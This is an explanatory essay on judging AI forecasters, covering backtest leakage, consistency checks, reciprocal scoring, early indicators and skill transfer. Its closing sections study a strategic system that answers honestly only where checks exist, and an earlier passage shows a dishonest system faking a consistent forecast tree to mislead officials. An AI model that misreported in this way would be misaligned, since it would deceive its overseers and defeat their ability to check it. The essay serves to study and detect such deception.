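Forecasting systems that search the web can find the answers to past questions there. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran Google searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, a page gave the answer directly. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned an article from 2016 with a list of related stories beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023.

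El Lahib and colleagues tested the model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model scored 0.242 (lower is better) when given clean pages, barely better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 when given pages with major leaks. These were the worst-affected questions, so the average effect on a whole backtest would be smaller.

The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a more careful backtest. His system, BLF, searches the web step by step while updating a probability and a written summary of the evidence. It has four defences against leakage:

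- The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
- A second AI model reads each result and discards any that mention later events.
- Tools that fetch data, such as share prices, stop at the forecast date.
- The system can't open web addresses that might show how the question resolved.

A third AI model then audited 2,272 search results. It found later information in 21 of the roughly 1,375 that passed the filter, a leakage rate of 1.5%. The filter had caught 320 other leaks but also removed 577 harmless results, so BLF had less evidence than it would have had in a live test. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a similar rate, 1.37% of 10,000 search results, also based on an audit by an AI model. No human checked the BLF audit, but human reviewers of the *OracleProto* audit confirmed all 137 leaks the auditor had flagged and found none in a sample of 1,000 results the auditor had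 passed.

Even if few search results leak the outcome, many questions can be affected, because each involves many results. In Murphy's audit, leaks affected 14 of 200 questions. If each leak helped as much as the leaky pages helped gpt-oss-120b, the average Brier score would look about 0.009 better than it would without leaks. That is more than three times the expected penalty for saying 75% instead of an honest 70%. Many of the leaks probably helped less than that, but even a backtest with this few leaks could hide a small misreport.

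Saving the evidence in advance is safer. Bosse and colleagues collected their web research in October 2025, while the outcomes were still unknown. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, they gave it GPT-5's October research and told it the date was still October. A judge could do the same with any new model on its release day and have a score within hours, as long as the model's training data ended before the events.

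The time between a model's training cutoff and its release varies a lot, and it limits how many past questions a judge can use. According to Murphy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data ended in January 2025, while GPT-5.4's ran to August. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's training period overlapped heavily with its questions, which made the model look better at forecasting than it was. The newest models therefore tend to have the fewest usable past questions.

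A clean backtest shows the current model's skill and calibration, which is more than officials can learn about that model by waiting. The backtest reveals less about honesty, because a system that recognises an old question can infer that the judge already knows the answer.

### Consistency without outcomes

Consistency tests don't need outcomes, past or future, so a judge can apply them today to a claim about 2037. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues use ten consistency rules. In the table, f(A) is the forecast probability that A happens.

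| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | f(A) + f(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | f(A) = f(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | f(A) ≤ f(B) if A implies B |
| And | f(A and B) is at most the smaller of f(A) and f(B), and at least f(A) + f(B) − 1 |
| Or | f(A or B) is at least the larger of f(A) and f(B), and at most their sum |
| And–or | f(A) + f(B) = f(A and B) + f(A or B) |
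| But | f(A or B) = f(A) + f(B but not A) |
| Conditional | f(A) × f(B if A) = f(A and B) |
| Double conditional | f(A) × f(B if A) × f(C if A and B) = f(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | f(A) = f(B) × f(A if B) + (1 − f(B)) × f(A if not B) |

Suppose a system gives a dam a 50% chance of failing by 2037 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not failing. The two should add up to 100%. A rival who answers 45% and 55% instead beats the system's total logarithmic score by about 0.01, whether or not the dam fails. Paleka and colleagues use this guaranteed gain as their measure of inconsistency and count a check as failed if the gain is 0.01 or more. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

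They then compared forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that had since resolved. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the measure and question set, so the more consistent forecasters were usually also more accurate. Correlations for individual checks varied more. The conditional check reached 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms, while the negation check was at −0.36 on questions written from news articles.

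Part of the correlation arises because more capable models do better on tasks in general. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but provides no information.

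Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks that a judge can score now, even though the questions don't resolve until 2028. But consistency may be becoming less useful for telling models apart. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on two simple kinds of consistency, and most did very well on both.

A coherent lie still passes, which is the more basic objection. The system that believes each dam has a 20% chance of failing within ten years could truthfully report a 2.2% chance of failure in the first year and still say 5% for the whole decade. This satisfies the consequence rule, because the ten-year risk is higher than the one-year risk. It implies that the yearly risk falls to about a seventh after the first year, which an engineer might find odd in an ageing dam, but it breaks no rule of probability. The one-year forecasts would also score well when they resolved.

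Consistency checks are better at catching careless lies, in which a system changes one answer but not the related ones. A failed check doesn't prove that a system lied, though, since o1-mini failed hundreds of them with no apparent reason to lie.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Another way to score a forecast before its outcome is known is to compare it with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Each forecaster expects the others to research the question carefully, so the best way to predict their answer is to do the same research. The organisers can pay out within days, even on a question about the next century.

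To test the idea on questions whose answers would become known, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for forecasting close to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received prizes at random. The typical errors below are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

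| Basis for the prizes | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

The difference between the first two groups was well within chance, and both did significantly better than the control group. On a second measure, which also covered how well people judged their own uncertainty, those scored for accuracy did somewhat better (−0.61 against −0.51).

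This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match experts as to match reality. But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing on accuracy, so the target was tied to real outcomes. On a question that nobody can check, each group's target is only the other group's opinion. Karger and colleagues tried this, asking two teams of a dozen proven forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how pandemic policies would affect deaths. The teams largely agreed, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because each team was trying to match the other.

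Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. Each outcome is stable because none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer, only the 500 million outcome remains stable.

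The scoring also doesn't penalize a shared bias. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic earns more by being equally optimistic. Collusion is even easier, since two friends in different groups can agree on a number. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous and drawing forecasters from people with strong track records, but anonymity doesn't stop copies of one AI model from giving the same answer.

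Reciprocal scoring can reward a system that knows more than everyone else for making a false report. If only the system has noticed a crack in the dam, and it expects the other group to give the dam a 92% chance of holding, it scores best by saying 92% too, whatever it believes. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem of private information and propose large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But adding more forecasters doesn't help if they are all too weak to detect the crack.

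Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock advise treating such scores cautiously, as imperfect proxies for accuracy. They propose asking each long-run question twice, once for the forecaster's own view and once for a prediction of the other team's median. The prediction can be scored quickly, but the forecaster's own view can't be scored until the outcome is known. This lets a system disagree openly with the crowd, but the quick score measures only how well it predicts the crowd's answer.

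### Early indicators

The judge can also look for events that could happen soon and bear on the distant question. *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a method for finding them. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of the final outcome, then for events along the way that would change that probability substantially. Researchers turn these events into precise questions, and forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how far it would move their view of the final outcome. A question's "value of information" is how much its answer would change that view on average, so a question about an event that would change it greatly but almost certainly won't happen has little value.

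For the dam, an indicator might be whether seepage through the wall passes a certain level within six months. Suppose the system gives this a 40% chance, and gives the dam a 50% chance of failing within ten years if the seepage passes that level and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Its overall probability that the dam fails is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. Learning the six-month result would reduce its expected Brier score on the ten-year question from 0.177 to 0.129, a cut of 27%.

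McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then assessed. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). One of the best asked whether AI systems would do any of several drastic things by 2030, such as preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

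These estimates come from only eight forecasters, who made some of them in under a minute. The most informative question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI, would reduce their uncertainty about extinction by only about 6%, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions. An indicator that resolves in 2030 also comes too late for a model that is in service for only one year, so officials would need indicators that resolve within months.

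A dishonest system can build a consistent tree. It can say, truthfully, that the seepage has a 40% chance of passing the threshold, and then claim that the dam has only an 8% chance of failing if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. Its overall figure is then 3.8% instead of the honest 23%. Its seepage forecasts will be calibrated, and when the seepage rises it will revise its estimate to 8%, as it said it would. The system is lying about how seepage affects the chance of failure, which the judge can't score until 2037.

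The false tree also makes the indicator look useless. By the system's figures, learning about the seepage would reduce the expected Brier score by only 3%, so officials who let the system choose the indicators might not measure seepage at all. It is better for their own engineers to choose the indicators and compare the claimed link with the history of other dams. If heavy seepage has usually come before a collapse, the engineers can challenge the 8% immediately. They can't make this check when the link depends on something only the system understands.

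## Does forecasting skill carry over to questions of other kinds?

An honest forecaster can still be wrong. Suppose the dam system always reports what it believes and has an excellent record on questions that resolved within a few months. The officials also want it to answer questions unlike those in its record, and some of these differ much more than others.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
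| Already tested | Will seepage pass this level by June? |
| Longer horizon | Will the dam fail within 25 years? |
| Conditional | If the operator lowers the reservoir, will the dam fail this year? |
| Causal | Would lowering the reservoir make the dam safer? |
| Unprecedented | Will the dam survive a flood larger than any on record? |
| Never resolves | Should the village below the dam move? |

### The case for carry-over

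The same model answers all these questions, using the same knowledge. Knowing how concrete ages helps with a 25-year forecast as well as a six-month one, and starting from how often similar things have happened is nearly always useful. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) similarly argues that models should have some baseline understanding of policy, strategy and philosophy from their general training, even though their answers in these areas are hard to check.

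Training experiments provide more direct evidence. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) used AI models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 forecasting questions with short written answers, usually a name or a place. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for correct answers and for a good Brier score. On 302 later questions, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model.

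The training also improved the model's calibration on three standard tests that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA, which covers facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which cover reasoning. The model's forecasts of events up to 2028 became more consistent, by 44% on a measure of how much a trader could gain from contradictions between them and by 19% on a statistical measure.

A model can learn from news events when to be confident, and apply this to exam questions. This is valuable because a system that can recognize when a question is beyond its ability can warn the officials. But a model can learn to lower its confidence in a chemistry answer from 90% to 30% without learning any chemistry.

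Some skills carried over less well. Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on questions with written answers. It did not get better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, although both kinds were about world events, so they had to include both in the training. Rewarding a model only for correct answers also made it so overconfident that it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of zero.

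Other experiments also had mixed results. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model trained on the outcomes of real events also made better forecasts on 293 Metaculus questions written by other people. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training a model to judge its confidence on mathematics problems improved its calibration on general knowledge and science questions. But in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard statistical corrections for overconfidence made calibration worse on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that had not supplied the original data. A small language model trained to make the corrections still worked well on those questions.

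Even among ordinary forecasting questions, skill varies with the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts in some areas and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours. A system's forecasting record can also reflect other people's skill. As *The copier line* showed, AI systems owe much of their success on market questions to the market price, and there is no market price for whether the village should move.

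### Longer horizons

In 2015 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research popularised the idea of superforecasters, wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious" and the occasional lucky hit. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes this passage and contrasts it with a later Tetlock study that had somewhat more encouraging results.

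*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. The last of these questions could not be resolved until 2022.

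| | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Increase for each extra year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation were much better than other forecasters at telling which countries were likely to proliferate. They also beat a benchmark that used the true frequency of proliferation, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on borders had no such advantage, and on that topic everyone's accuracy fell faster as they forecast further ahead. A good short-run record may therefore be a better guide to long-run accuracy on subjects where experts understand what drives events.

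The evidence is limited, though. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, proliferation experts gave this an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts have the better record so far. But the two groups' estimates for the next hundred years were almost the same, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group has the better record hardly changes the forecast. The ranking would also have been reversed if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, because the experts' Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73.

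*Hurdles* describes how a short record can favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 0% every year will have a perfect record until it happens, which takes 50 years on average. After ten years, there is an 82% chance that this forecaster is ahead of one who correctly says 2%. A system trained on questions that resolve within months could learn the same habit of predicting no change, and the habit would work well on most of those questions.

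*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasts over longer horizons without a long wait by using the strategy game Freeciv, in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers gave AI models a detailed report on a game at turn 60 and asked what would happen later. A typical question was whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The researchers then let the computer play on and scored the answers.

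Nine leading models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. The score was 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had no trouble reading the reports.

Skill at real-world forecasting partly carried over to the game. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead. It fell to 0.17 at 150 turns, a correlation that could easily be due to chance, then rose to 0.48 at 210 turns. It was 0.43 over all horizons. Scores in the game correlated about as strongly (0.48) with an index of general AI capability, so the overlap may reflect general ability more than a specific talent for forecasting.

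Forethought suggests another test. If developers could train a highly capable model on old data alone, testers could score its long-range forecasts immediately. A model trained only on text written up to 1990, for instance, could forecast the next 25 years. Testers already run similar backtests over periods of months, and this one would carry the same risk that some later information slips into the training data.

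### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct attempt to connect short-run accuracy with long-run forecasts. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

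This does not show that forecasting skill fails to carry over. Nobody knows yet which long-run estimates are right, so the institute could only check whether accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates than inaccurate ones. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%. If all the accurate forecasters say 5% and the inaccurate ones split evenly between 1% and 9%, the correlation between accuracy and estimate is zero, even though skill has carried over perfectly.

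The participants were also too similar in skill for a clear test. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Such a narrow range of skill weakens any correlation with skill. If the correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates were 0.5 in the general population, and skill varied only a third as much among the participants, the expected correlation among them would be about 0.19. Measuring each person's skill on just 38 questions would reduce it further, and with 169 people, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction.

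Many of the short-run questions couldn't have settled the dispute, because superforecasters and experts often gave similar answers to them while disagreeing strongly about extinction. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. A high score may therefore partly have reflected a willingness to predict that little would happen, which is weak evidence of skill at judging extinction risk.

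The tournament therefore doesn't settle the question. It gives officials no reason to ignore a good forecaster's long-run estimates, but it doesn't support choosing between two estimates based on who did better on short-run questions.

### Conditional questions and causal questions

A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens. Policymakers need such forecasts because the condition is often a decision they have to make. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the questions. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement, and the institute was preparing a new benchmark.

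Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a decision would cause. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 dams, 100 are cracked. In a given year, a cracked dam has a 40% chance of failing with a full reservoir and a 20% chance with a lowered one. For a sound dam, the chances are 2% and 1%. Lowering the reservoir halves the risk at every dam. But operators mostly lower reservoirs when they are worried, so in this example they do it at 80 of the cracked dams and 20 of the sound ones. About 16% of the dams with lowered reservoirs will then fail, compared with about 3% of the others.

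A system that reports 16% and 3% is honest, and its forecasts will be calibrated, but officials who took those numbers as advice would keep every reservoir full.

Alexander's possible remedy is to forecast separately for each combination of background facts. Comparing cracked dams with cracked dams and sound dams with sound ones makes the benefit of lowering the reservoir obvious. Ten yes-or-no facts would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company is trying something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method can work only if the system includes the facts that matter, so more combinations won't help if nobody has recorded which dams are cracked.

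Causal forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody can observe the same dam with its reservoir both full and lowered. In Freeciv, testers can make this kind of comparison by copying a saved game, changing one thing and letting both versions continue.

Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They had nine models forecast the changed game, first without information about the change and then with it. All nine did better, on average, with the information. Their scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models could therefore predict some of the effects of the changes.

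A separate check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when Lee and colleagues added a condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. With the real change of government, its score worsened to 0.360, again worse than always saying 50%, and a forecast can be this poor even if it improves on one that ignores the change.

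Lee and colleagues present these results as demonstrations, not as a full test of causal forecasting. They also warn that Freeciv's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to predicting human opponents. Alexander argues that the *difference* between ordinary and causal forecasting might still be similar in the game and the real world. That is plausible, but it also assumes that a finding from the game carries over to the real world.

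### Unprecedented events and the case of AI progress

A forecaster's record on ordinary events is weak evidence of how it handles shocks. Testers can generate plenty of shocks in the strategy game Freeciv. Lee and colleagues describe one analysis in which a model had to estimate the level that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. For the most distant turns, the treasury fell below that level about half the time.

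AI is the clearest real-world example of a field where a good forecasting record did not carry over. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included four questions about AI progress that had resolved by mid-2025. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

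| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening. But faster progress in AI made all of them more likely, so it is fairer to count the forecasts as one large mistake about the speed of progress than as four separate mistakes.

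According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have continued to make this kind of mistake, underestimating AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, that year. On 20 November, the day after Alexander's essay appeared, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community around Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This miss would mean little by itself, but it follows several years of errors in the same direction.

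The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, so a judge who looked only at their average score would not have known to distrust them about AI.

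*Hurdles* suggests some possible reasons. Forecasters may have adapted to a period of slow technological change, and rules such as "things will change more slowly than you think" may work well until progress speeds up. Forecasters may also not have considered what turned out to be true, in which case weighing the evidence carefully would not have helped much.

A forecaster can also do well on technical questions and worse on political ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the scenario's technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would develop into AI agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Nardo thinks this matters more now because politics and the economy increasingly determine how AI develops. Extending a steady trend works well for predicting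 computing power, but elections offer few such trends.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the risk of catastrophes, including ones that AI might cause. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) supports this use of the models by pointing out that the best of them approach superforecasters' accuracy. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Because those estimates are conditional on the speed of AI progress and concern events without precedent, the models' record on ordinary questions is a weak reason to trust these forecasts.

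The dashboard may still be useful, because human estimates are not obviously better. The institute cites expert estimates of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. The institute calls its automated forecasts a supplement to asking people. Models can also repeat their forecasts every week, which makes it easier to see what kind of news changes the forecasts.

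### Questions that never resolve

Some forecasts cannot be resolved in practice. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that the data needed to check a long-range forecast may be secret or unreliable, and that a government may stop collecting it long before the forecast is due. Other questions are too vague to resolve. *Hurdles* mentions at least five definitions of "human-level" AI, and whether AI "goes well" depends on whether one compares the result with extinction or the best possible future.

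A judge can replace a vague question with several precise ones. The system's forecasting skill may carry over well to each of these, but someone still has to decide how well the precise questions capture the vague one.

Explanations are harder to test, because a forecaster can predict an event without understanding it. Suppose a system has learned that dams from the 1930s fail more often than newer ones. Its forecasts could be good even if it wrongly blames the concrete when the real cause is the spillway design. The mistake would matter once officials spent their budget on new concrete. They could discover it by checking how old dams with new spillways perform, but some rival explanations predict the same results for everything anyone will ever observe.

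Forethought notes that work aimed at understanding the world, such as policy analysis and philosophy, usually gets weaker feedback than work on building technology, and that political bias is more of a problem there. Developers can't correct a model's errors on questions in these fields by waiting for outcomes. Forethought suggests training models on expert feedback instead, and running experiments to find out which kinds of argument tend to lead people to the truth. Those experiments need questions whose answers the researchers already know, so the results would also have to carry over to questions whose answers they don't know.

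Forecasting skill helps with only part of a value judgement. Whether a village below a dam should move depends on how likely the dam is to fail, how many people would escape and what a move would cost, and a good forecaster can help with all of these. It also depends on how much it matters that families have lived there for generations. A system's Brier score would be the same whether it gave that great weight or none.

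## Could a system be honest only where it expects to be checked?

A system can be skilled enough to answer an untested question well and still misreport what it believes. Suppose the dam system can judge the ten-year risk of failure about as well as it judges next month's seepage. Even if its seepage forecasts have scored well for years, officials can't tell from that record alone whether its ten-year figure is honest, because a system that tells the truth only where it expects to be checked would have the same record.

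The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out this problem in a 2020 essay, *Inaccessible Information*. Christiano counts a fact as accessible if people can get it from an AI system through direct checking or transfer, and as inaccessible otherwise. Direct checking lets officials train a system to forecast seepage, because they can measure the seepage themselves. Transfer happens when the simplest model that gets one thing right also gets something else right without extra training. A model that predicts tomorrow's seepage by simulating how water moves through the dam may also predict next year's, because the same simulation can run for longer.

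Christiano thought transfer was unreliable and didn't know whether long-range predictions would be accessible. In his examples, people can check what Alice will say but not what she is thinking, and they can check whether a machine will break tomorrow but not whether a component has damage that is hard to observe. A model that predicts breakdowns well may do so by representing the damage in some form, but it can be scored on those predictions without ever describing the damage.

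Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there successfully train a model to predict where the planets will appear. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, but they can't work that out from the model's millions of internal numbers. They could train the model to add an explanation in words and reward explanations that are short and plausible, but this would produce a model that is good at sounding plausible to people who don't know the answer.

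A reader objected that the model might not contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without them. This is a fair point about predictive skill, but it doesn't make the explanation safer to trust, because a model with no true explanation would still earn its reward by inventing one.

### Two policies with the same record

An honest policy answers every question with what the system believes. Christiano compares it with an "instrumental policy", which chooses each answer to get the best score. The simpler label "strategic" covers any system that tells the truth only where a check makes that worthwhile.

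| Question | Honest answer | Strategic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will seepage pass this level by June? | The system's real probability | The same, because a proper score rewards it |
| Will the dam fail within 25 years? | The system's real probability | A figure that the officials find believable today |
| Does the wall contain damage that no instrument can detect? | What the system believes | Whatever sounds most convincing |

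The two policies give the same answer to the June question because the scoring works. The better the officials score answers to checkable questions, the more closely a strategic system imitates an honest one on those questions.

Training can produce a strategic policy without any hostility or secret plan, because it keeps whatever scores well. Christiano suspected that a strategic policy might be easier to learn than an honest one. The strategic policy only has to replace one question with another, while the honest policy needs extra machinery to turn the model's internal representation of the damage into words. A weak model would do this replacement badly because it understands too little about its testers. A model that understands them well can score at least as well as an honest one, and better wherever the truth looks slightly wrong to them. Consistency checks don't distinguish the two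 policies either, because a capable strategic system would choose consistent answers.

The Alignment Research Center, a research group that Christiano worked with, wrote a technical report on the problem and ran a contest to solve it. Alexander (2022), in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, explains the report's main example, an AI that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to follow. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the guarding AI knows. They might get a "direct translator", which passes on what the AI knows, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the camera footage would believe. If the people who label the training examples ever make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. If they make none, the training can't distinguish the two, as with Friedl and colleagues' code-checking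 AI.

Later events are better labels than human opinions. A dam fails or holds regardless of what officials believed, so forecasting removes the advantage the simulator gets from human mistakes, but the two policies still score equally well.

### Possible remedies

Christiano listed several ways to favour the honest policy but was not confident in any of them. Weak models may report what they believe, in which case each version of a model could help to check the next before strategic answers develop. Training could also penalise computation, which would favour honest reporting because a strategic system has to work out what is true and then also decide what to say. But developers rely on training's preference for simple models, and Christiano doubted that they could replace it with a preference for models that use little computation and still build competitive systems.

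Another idea is to require two models that can't communicate to give the same account, on the theory that the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. Christiano considered this unlikely to work. The models could also agree by both predicting what the officials would find convincing. He was also sceptical of keeping a model ignorant of how its testers work, because a plan that depends on a clever system not understanding its own situation tends to fail as the system improves.

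The Alignment Research Center's report discusses a test that is like a trick for exposing a fake translator. An employer who suspects that a Chinese translator is making things up can hand over a recording in Klingon and see whether a fluent translation comes back. Alexander describes the equivalent for an AI, which is to change how the underlying system works and see whether the reporter's answers stay just as smooth. Officials could similarly scramble the dam's sensor readings in secret. An honest report should then become uncertain or strange, while one that repeats what the officials expect would barely change. This would catch a strategic system that failed to notice the scrambling, but one that noticed could pretend to be confused.

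Flint took Christiano's argument further and concluded that scoring outputs is the wrong way to get an honest system. Machine learning searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well on an evaluation, but no evaluation can measure honesty about things the evaluators don't know. Flint argued that people instead need to look inside the system and see that it honestly searches for an explanation and honestly reports what it finds. Engineers design aeroplanes and microwaves without relying on this kind of search, and Flint suggested that AI development could rely on it less too.

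Christiano answered that design was then doing far worse than search in AI, though AI systems might become good designers. Another reader asked what happens when a system that people designed and fully understand reads a book. It then has knowledge that no designer put there, so the problem returns. Flint accepted that a designed system would probably still use search to understand the world. This weakens the proposal a good deal, because the officials want the dam system for what it has worked out by itself.

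*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) offers a proof consistent with Flint's diagnosis. It concludes that a supervisor of limited ability who sees only a system's text can't distinguish an honest system from one that fabricates plausibly, whatever the system's size or training. As a way around this, the paper proposes having the system produce signals that it can't control independently of what it knows. A judge can compare a resolved forecast with the outcome, but has only the text to go on when a claim can't be resolved.

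### What a clean record does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a record on the judge's opinion:

odds after the record = odds before × (chance of this record from an honest system ÷ chance of this record from a strategic system)

If both systems would produce the same record, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a thousand more seepage forecasts.

The record still has some value, because it rules out systems that lie even where they can be caught. Suppose the officials begin by thinking that the system is honest with 60% probability, strategic with 20%, and a careless liar with 20%. A long clean record eliminates the careless liar and leaves the other two at 75% and 25%, still in their original ratio of three to one. The officials now have good reason to be more confident in the system's honesty, but no number of seepage forecasts will raise its probability above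 75%. To go further, they need a different kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the system.

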